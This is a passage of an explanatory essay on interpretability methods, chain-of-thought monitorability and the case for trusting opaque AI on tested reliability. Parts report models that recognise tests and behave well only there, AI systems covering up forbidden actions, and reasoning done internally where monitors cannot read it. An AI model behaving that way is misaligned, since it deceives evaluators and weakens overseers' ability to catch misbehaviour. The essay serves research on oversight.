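Activation patching replaces an activation instead of removing it. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the engineer runs the fraud check on a customer with no changes, but replaces the first neuron's activation with the one from a customer for whom only the card company's record changed. Network A now outputs 1 because its first neuron counts changes in either record, while Network B still outputs 0 because its first neuron responds only to the bank's record.

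For both methods, the researcher must already have some idea of which part to change and which inputs to compare. Trying every part is easy with two neurons but takes a lot of computation with millions.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, like the one in XNNTab, to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of a very large number. It has two parts and a loss:

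Encoder: f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Df + b′

Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the list of activations at one place in the language model.
- f is the list of feature activations, usually much longer than x, and fᵢ is the activation of feature i.
- E and D are tables of weights, b and b′ are lists of biases, and training sets all four.
- x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, and ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them.
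- λ is the penalty on active features. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once and tell a reader nothing.

Suppose a layer has only two activations but stores four concepts. A positive first activation stands for dogs and a negative one for tax. A positive second activation stands for rain and a negative one for Latin. The encoder needs one row of weights per concept: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). For x = (−3, 0), the four features are 0, 3, 0 and 0, so the text is about tax. The decoder turns these features back into (−3, 0), so the loss is just the penalty, 3λ.

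Training would settle on a value slightly below 3. If the tax feature has activation f, the loss is (3 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 3 − λ/2, so the penalty makes active features look weaker than they are. If a text is equally about dogs and tax, the two cancel, x is (0, 0), and the autoencoder detects neither, so overlapping storage works only for concepts that rarely occur together.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. To label a feature, people look at the passages that activate it most and decide what those passages have in common. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team held its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

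Sparse autoencoders have done less well on practical tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that the Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 working on them. The team had predicted that a probe built on a few of the autoencoders' features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Attempts to use the features to remove knowledge from a model also went poorly. The team now thinks it spent too long reducing the reconstruction error, since nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

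### Transcoders and the replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents at one place, but not how the model computed it. A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), made of neurons like those in the fraud check, process the information at each position. Each layer adds its result to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream.

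A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and learns to produce the MLP's output, using sparse features in between. It can therefore stand in for the MLP, and a researcher can follow the computation through features instead of neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

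aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₖ = D(1,k)a₁ + D(2,k)a₂ + … + D(k,k)aₖ

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, aₖ is the list of feature activations there, and Eₖ is the encoder. D(j,k) is the decoder that carries features from layer j to layer k, and ŷₖ is the imitation of the real MLP output, yₖ. JumpReLU leaves a value alone if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimizes

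Σₖ ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖² + λ ΣₖΣᵢ tanh(c dₖᵢ aₖᵢ)

In the second term, aₖᵢ is the activation of feature i at layer k, dₖᵢ is the overall size of that feature's decoder weights, and c is a constant. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1. Switching a feature on therefore adds at most λ to the term, but strengthening an already strong feature adds almost nothing, which reduces the shrinkage in the dogs-and-tax example.

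Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features on a small 18-layer language model. It chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time, though the test was demanding because it included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, the team therefore corrects the replacement model. It adds error nodes to make up any difference between the transcoders' outputs and the MLPs', and holds the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models take the same steps.

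### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the parts of the corrected replacement affect one another on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct paths from s to t. Since the attention patterns are fixed, the total input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges. In Network A, for the customer with two changed records, the edges into the output are 2 × 1 = 2 from the first neuron and 1 × (−2) = −2 from the second. They add up to the output of 0 and show how it came about, whereas SHAP gave only two zeros.

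The graphs for a language model are much bigger. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A program removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People then label the features and group those with similar meanings and roles.

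### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorized a similar sentence from its training data.

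The graph contains the two steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, and these activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, and these activate others that raise the probability of naming one. The team calls this second group "say a capital".
3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate features that favour the token "Austin".
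4. "Austin" gets the highest probability, and the model outputs it.

The graph also connects the Dallas features directly to "Austin", skipping Texas. The model appears to work out the answer through Texas and use a shortcut at the same time.

Everything so far describes the replacement model. To test whether it also held for Haiku, the original model, the team changed Haiku's activations. Inhibiting a group of features here means holding them at a negative multiple of their usual value.

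| Change made in Haiku | Effect |
|---|---|
| Inhibit the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Inhibit the capital features | "Say a capital" weakens and the Texas features hardly change |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | Haiku completes the sentence with something that isn't a capital |
| Inhibit Texas and activate California | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

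The California features came from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This swap is the most convincing of the tests, because merely memorizing a sentence about Dallas would not explain why the model names California's capital when someone changes the state. The team had also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so it couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. Swapping in a place that was not an American state sometimes worked too, but required a stronger intervention.

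In this case the researchers could have guessed the steps and tested them with probes and patching, but they were surprised by how Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until it reached the last word and then pick a rhyme. When they inhibited the plan for "rabbit", the model rewrote the line so that it ended naturally in "habit". They found such planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacked the right features.

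### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas and rabbit examples are among the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that even their best cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The work is also slow. A trained person may spot the main steps within ten minutes, but usually needs an hour or two to get the overall picture of one short prompt, and the tests take longer. No team could work through all of a chatbot's answers by hand at that rate.

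Part of the computation is missing from every graph. An error node marks where the transcoder got something wrong, but it has no label or incoming edges, so the error can't be traced back any further. The graph also omits how the model computes which earlier tokens to attend to. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the small 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "National" seems to have almost no influence, though the model must somehow account for the "N" already being there. The team suspects that the word acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the method doesn't explain.

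Other groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In a joint report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode say that these versions reproduced many of the original findings. They add two problems of their own:

- A graph is a record of one run. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To find the general rule, someone has to compare the graphs for many similar prompts.
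- A transcoder can break up a pattern that the model represents as a whole. There is evidence that some models place numbers along a shape like a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. The graphs for addition contain something more like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers.

In Creel's terms, an attribution graph gives a partial view of a single run, and reaching functional transparency takes much more work. This limits what an auditor can conclude from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing dangerous would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

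### Neurons and parameters as the parts

Researchers can avoid the errors of a replacement network by analyzing the original directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own MLP neurons describe its computation about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This let them trace circuits from neuron to neuron, using gradients to measure each neuron's influence. If neurons are good enough, researchers don't have to train a second network or wonder whether it takes the same steps as the first. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that most neurons are understandable even in the largest models, a claim many researchers would dispute.

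*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are also useful. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. A researcher can therefore use its activation to detect a topic and its fixed list to push the model towards that topic. The neurons Shone and Dunlap chose detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The chosen neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also looked at "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which someone who only questioned the model could easily miss.

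Another approach starts from the weights, which stay the same for every prompt. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes parameter decomposition, which splits a network's full list of parameters into components that add up to the original. The method optimizes the components to make each one simple and to minimize how many are needed for any one input. For Network A, one component could hold the weights of the counting neuron and another those of the correcting neuron. For a customer with one changed record, the network needs only the first component, and deleting the second leaves the output at 1. For a customer with two changed records, it needs both.

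This method has an advantage over transcoders because it can in principle split the parameters of attention layers as well. It also identifies parts of a general mechanism, not just how the network processed one prompt. But finding the components is a hard optimization problem, and the first demonstrations used small artificial networks whose mechanisms the team already knew.

### The Jacobian lens

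Sometimes a researcher only wants to know which concepts a model is using partway through, without tracing every connection. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens for this purpose in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. The lens uses the slopes from a middle layer to the final layer, which determines the next token. In outline, it computes

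Jₖ = average of ∂h_final/∂hₖ

scores = U Jₖ hₖ

Here hₖ is the list of activations at layer k, h_final is the list at the final layer, and the average runs over many positions in many texts. U is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The result is a list of the words that the activations at layer k would typically make more likely. For instance, a researcher could look for "Texas" near the top of this list while Haiku processes the sentence about Dallas.

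According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), when someone asks Claude what it is thinking about, its answer tends to match what the lens finds in the workspace, and Claude can change the workspace's contents on request. A concept can be active in the workspace without appearing in the output. But Gurnee and colleagues describe the contents as a small, privileged set of representations on top of much more automatic processing. The lens covers what the model could readily put into words and reveals little about the rest.

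A single extreme slope can also distort the average. If a small change raises the score of "Texas" by 3 at one position and by 1 at another but lowers it by 40 at a third, the average is −12, although two of the three slopes are positive. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version, the J++ lens, that deals with such noise. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor results. It also calculates the slopes differently and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was more reliable than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

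### AI agents as investigators

Much of the human work in these methods is reading features, forming a guess and testing it, and AI agents can now do some of this. In Shone and Dunlap's study, a Claude agent chose some of the neurons by reading the passages that activated them. In *J-space, open models*, a Claude model helped Elie plan experiments with the Jacobian lens on open models. The model then ran them almost unaided and wrote most of the article. Elie, who claims no expertise in the subject, would never have had time to do this alone. Because the model did so much of the work, few people have checked the results.

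*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses language models to translate activations into sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together and give higher rewards to descriptions that preserve more of the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped auditors find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. In a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, the agents did better with this tool than without it.

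The descriptions are far easier to read than a graph with thousands of edges. But training directly rewards them only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being true, so the team checked its case studies with other methods.

### A change of aims

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards explaining a model completely in terms of parts that people can understand and how those parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that this had changed over the past year. The team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction.

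Lindsey gives practical reasons for taking neural networks apart. Developers have relied on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but newer models do more of the work internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led a model to do such things, and developers want to predict how training will affect the next model.

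Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, though they did not rule it out or ask others to stop trying. They now choose a concrete task with a measurable result and use the simplest method that works. The example they follow is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, so the researchers had corrected a misleading test without knowing how most of the model worked.

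Other researchers still pursue the larger goal. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train sparse models whose circuits are easier to take apart. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks is much better than most of the field had feared, and wants agents to run large numbers of experiments on neurons. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that researchers who plan only for results within ten years will miss the most important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

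## The case for having models write out their reasoning

Attribution graphs take even trained people a long time to read. Current language models also write out how they are working through a hard question before they answer it, and anyone can read this text, called a chain of thought, at ordinary speed. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. They come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), among others.

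Earlier systems did not write out their reasoning. The bank's fraud check outputs a 0 or a 1, and an image classifier outputs a label, so anyone who wants to know the steps has to examine the inside of the network or guess at them from outside. Written reasoning also comes before the answer, unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation. The model takes this text as input when it produces the answer, so the text can be part of the calculation. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading this text can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than looking only at a model's actions and final outputs.

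### Why writing helps the network

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each token it outputs. Wider layers let it do more calculations in parallel, but not more in sequence. Attention doesn't remove this limit, because it carries information from earlier tokens to later ones but always from a lower layer to a higher one. A result computed near the top can return to the bottom only if the network outputs it as a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass.

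Suppose a problem gives this rule: if a number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1. The question is what 7 becomes after six applications. The full working is

7 → 22 → 11 → 34 → 17 → 52 → 26

Each step needs the previous result, which determines whether to halve or triple. A network that has not memorized the sequence, and whose layers can apply the rule only twice per pass, cannot get from 7 to 26 in one pass. It can get to 11 and write that down, continue from 11 to 17 and write that down, and then reach 26 on the third pass. The table counts each number as one token and shows what a reader would see from networks of different ability.

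| Applications per pass | Numbers in the text | Intermediate results missing from the text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11, 17, 26 | 22, 34, 52 |
| 3 | 34, 26 | 22, 11, 17, 52 |
| 6 | 26 | 22, 11, 34, 17, 52 |

The total amount of work matters less than the longest run of steps that depend on one another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but one layer can add four pairs, the next can add the four results in two pairs, and a third can add the remaining two numbers, so the network can find the sum without writing anything.

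### What a transformer can compute with and without text

Computer scientists have turned this intuition into theorems by comparing transformers with circuits of simple gates. The theorems use a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains the proof. A few levels of gates can imitate each layer of the transformer, with majority gates handling the averages that attention needs. Because the number of layers is fixed, the circuit's depth is fixed too. A transformer that answers immediately can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰.

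*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much intermediate text adds to what a transformer can compute. The table below gives the results, with a later improvement to the second row.

| Written tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
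| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can, such as following five cups through a long list of swaps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof for the last row has a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including which symbol it wrote and which way it moved, so the text serves as the machine's memory. To read the tape at the current position, the transformer adds up all the past movements, finds the last time the machine was in the same place, and retrieves the symbol it wrote there.

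*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes a related theorem by Li and colleagues, under which a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any circuit of T gates if it may write T steps. The rule in the fraud check, "x1 or x2, and not both", takes four gates: an OR, an AND, a NOT and a final AND. For a customer with two changed records, a transformer could write the gates' outputs in turn as 1, 1, 0, 0, although this circuit is so shallow that it doesn't need to.

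The theorems come with several assumptions:

- The number of layers stays the same while inputs grow without limit. The theorems do not say at what length a particular model will fail.
- The numbers inside the network have a precision of about log n bits. A network with a fixed number of bits could do less, and one with unlimited precision could do more, but no real computer offers that.
- The constructions in the last two rows use a simplified form of attention, in which each part gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest. They also slightly change which positions a token can attend to and how layers rescale their inputs.
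- Nobody has proved that following the cups is outside TC⁰, though most complexity theorists expect it. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that even the question of whether TC⁰ equals P was open.

The theorems also concern what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters. Training may never find those parameters.

### When the text has to contain the steps

If a task needs more dependent steps than a standard transformer can do in one pass, the model must write some intermediate results into the text to solve it. This is the main reason to expect written reasoning to be informative on long tasks. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written text, and calculates upper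 limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. A trained model may use much less depth than its limit allows, so a low limit is more informative than a high one.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that no training method can compress the reasoning for an inherently serial task into a few tokens. Adding filler tokens doesn't help, because their content is fixed in advance and can't carry results from one step to the next. But the same theory also covers tasks where deleting the whole chain of thought doesn't reduce accuracy. For example, a model can determine whether two address records agree in its first forward pass. The paragraph it writes before answering may describe that computation, but the architecture doesn't require it to.

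Even on long tasks, the guarantee is narrow. In the number problem, a model that can apply the rule only twice before writing has to write something equivalent to 11 and 17, but it can leave out 22, 34 and 52. *Ceiling of a Task* shows that when a chain of reasoning leaves out serial work, a quick automatic check cannot grade that step without redoing the work.

The text may also contain the relevant information in a form that people and other models cannot easily understand. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes this problem from text that lacks the information. The theorems apply only to missing information, since a model could store intermediate results just as well in private abbreviations as in English. An influence that takes effect within a single pass may not appear in the text at all. In a medical example from *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*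 (2026), the patient's sex strongly affected the diagnosis, but this effect almost never appeared in the reasoning.

### Raw reasoning and summaries

Companies that offer commercial models commonly withhold the raw reasoning, which is the text that the model produces token by token and takes back in as input. They show users a shorter summary instead, which another model may have written. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), a study of leading models, describes their chain of thought as hidden. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for withholding the raw text.

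The argument from fixed depth applies only to the raw text. A summary plays no part in the calculation, so it is a post-hoc explanation, though it draws on much better material than LIME does. "I applied the rule six times and reached 26" would be a fair summary of the number problem, but it omits 11 and 17. A summary can also leave out a mistake the model made and then corrected, which may be just what a reader wants to know about. The developer can check the raw text, and so can a regulator if the developer hands it over, but a customer who disputes a decision usually can't. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can read everything it writes.

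### Newer models need to write less

AISI tests leading models before their release. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

In one of the institute's tests, models solve mathematics problems without writing any working, and each problem's difficulty is measured by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while the models AISI had tested earlier reached only about 6 minutes.

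Both times are estimates, and 40 minutes of a student's work may not involve a long series of steps that each depend on the last. A student tries one approach after another, while a network can try several at once or use what it learned from a similar problem in training. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorems, but readers can no longer assume that a model had to write out its working to solve a problem this difficult. A model may still write out its working in ordinary use, where nothing prevents it.

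Lindsey reported that Anthropic has seen the same trend in Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI tested the written text directly. According to its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the post *astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its own misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes. The ability to solve problems without writing improved as the base model's perplexity fell. (A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that makes it a chatbot.) Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

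perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens.

A plausible explanation for the link is that people often write down a result without the working, so a model has to reach the result in a single pass to predict it well. If so, developers can hardly avoid the side effect, because they train base models to lower perplexity. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, though it calls its measures imperfect proxies. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, posted on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the correlation and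 asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has done.

Developers may be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models specifically for this worked both on models whose reasoning had become less informative and on models whose reasoning had not. The researchers don't yet know how well the gains survive further training, particularly as models get better at working without text.

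### Reasoning in activations

A developer can also change the architecture to fit more steps between tokens. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. With 40 layers and four loops, it does 160 layers' worth of calculation in sequence before the model writes anything. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can work out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Writing a logarithmic number of tokens would not be enough, under the usual conjectures, and widening the layers would help only if they became impossibly large.

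GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which could explain why its reasoning text has become less informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares this with a simpler explanation, that more capable models make fewer mistakes and so need less text to recover from them. Changing the number of loops in a single model helps to separate the two explanations. But the researchers knew of only one open model family, Ouro, that allowed this and could also reason well, and they warn that their results may not hold for other families.

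Other experimental designs let the network reason without words. The network feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of turning them into a token. In the number problem, it would pass on activations representing 11, then activations representing 17, and the reader would see only 26. The theorem in *Ceiling of a Task* implies that a few such steps cannot replace a long serial calculation, just as a few tokens cannot. The network would still have to go through many intermediate results in order, but people would need a probe or another tool for interpreting activations to read them.

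## The case for relying on tested performance instead of visible steps

People who can't see how a system reaches its answers can still find out how often the answers are right. Several philosophers argue that knowing this is often enough to justify trusting the system. They think this trust should rest on evidence from outside the calculation, such as trials, a record of past failures and the judgement of experts.

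### Computational reliabilism

In the theory of knowledge, reliabilism holds that people are justified in a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if they can't explain the process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends it to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. A lucky run doesn't count, because the system must tend to get things right across an appropriate range of cases.

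*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the example of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff can reasonably believe that a dose is right because the program reliably gets doses right, although none of them can follow the calculation.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation methods give users a better reason to trust a model. When a second program explains an opaque model, the user needs a reason to think the explanation describes the model correctly. An attractive heat map doesn't provide one, so the user now has to decide whether to trust the second program. This objection applies to post-hoc methods such as LIME, but not to a points score, which needs no second program.

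The evidence for reliability comes from what these philosophers call reliability indicators. The original four were:

- verification and validation, which compare a program's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some incidental simplification in the model;
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods;
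- expert knowledge, including the judgement of the people who build and use the system.

Durán's example of a bad history is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults led to overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little and left out backup safety mechanisms, and its operators had no proper training in interpreting its cryptic error messages. An inspector could have discovered these failings without tracing the software's calculations.

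Durán argues that high accuracy alone does not make a system reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to separate criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 identity photographs, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels to rule out overfitting, its accuracy fell to 48%, as expected. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that it did not account for. In the 2026 version, the indicators therefore also cover how well a system fits established science and how it fares in debate among researchers.

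This makes the theory more plausible but harder to apply. Durán does not say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so two reviewers could examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades though its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on the observed effects.

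Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Researchers hoped high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because cancer and death were more common among people taking the supplements.

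Defenders of opaque medical AI conclude that when knowledge of causes is so patchy, a careful trial is better evidence than an account of the model's steps. They would treat a model much like a drug. The developer would state the model's exact task, test it on data from varied settings, and compare it with current care in a trial that follows new patients. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy and use it only for that task. By this standard, the pneumonia models that rated asthma patients as low-risk were right about patients who get the usual care, but using them to decide who needs that care would have been a mistake.

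Some of these defenders call a general preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. An accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it, and Creel notes that doctors often fail to use diagnostic aids that give no explanation, even when the aids have been shown to reduce errors.

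The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a pill contains the same substance in every hospital, while a model's inputs vary with the scanners, the record-keeping and the mix of patients. Success at one hospital therefore predicts success at another less reliably for a model than for a drug.

A reliable prediction also does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two cautious doctors can accept the prediction and still act differently. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Someone still has to weigh the risks. A review of the wider debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks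 explanations.

### Are human decisions any easier to see?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, complain of a double standard. They cite a committee of the British House of Lords, which considered it unacceptable to use AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. People rarely meet that standard. A loan officer may decide largely on a first impression. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards. Research on prejudicial publicity suggests that it affects judges and jurors in similar ways, however hard they try to be impartial. Appeals offer only a partial remedy, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a judge's view of a witness's credibility.

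Zerilli and colleagues still want explanations, but of the kind people give one another. For example, an insurer could tell a driver which factors raised the premium, or that driving less at night would have lowered it. They doubt that describing the network's internal workings would help the driver.

They also want stricter audits when more is at stake. An accreditation audit checks a decision-maker's qualifications in advance, as a degree does for a person and certification does for software. A performance audit repeatedly checks the work itself. They think accreditation may be enough for a system that recommends films, but that parole decisions and medical screening need both kinds of audit, whether a person or a machine decides.

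In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises and rejects it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, people are wrong to think it should be more transparent. The second is doubtful even if the first is true, because a judge and a risk score could both be too opaque. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that two kinds of situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. Zerilli and colleagues also make an exception, saying that stricter rules for AI would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

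### Imaging black holes

Astronomers can't check an image of a black hole against the object itself. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world into a virtual telescope nearly as wide as the Earth. Because the telescopes pick up only scattered samples of the signal, many different images fit the same data, and software has to fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that the image is smooth.

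The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration produces black hole images by several methods and compares them. It trusts the ring in these images because the ring appears across methods. The bright spots on the ring move when the method or its settings change, so the collaboration treats their positions as products of the software.

This takes time. The images published in 2019, 2024 and 2025 of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used data from 2017, 2018 and 2021. Neural networks could speed up the work, and Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, ask whether astronomers should insist on networks they can interpret. They propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method instead:

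1. Its training data covers a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of any bias that their own choices introduce.
3. They first test the method in a domain that other methods have already explored.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods.

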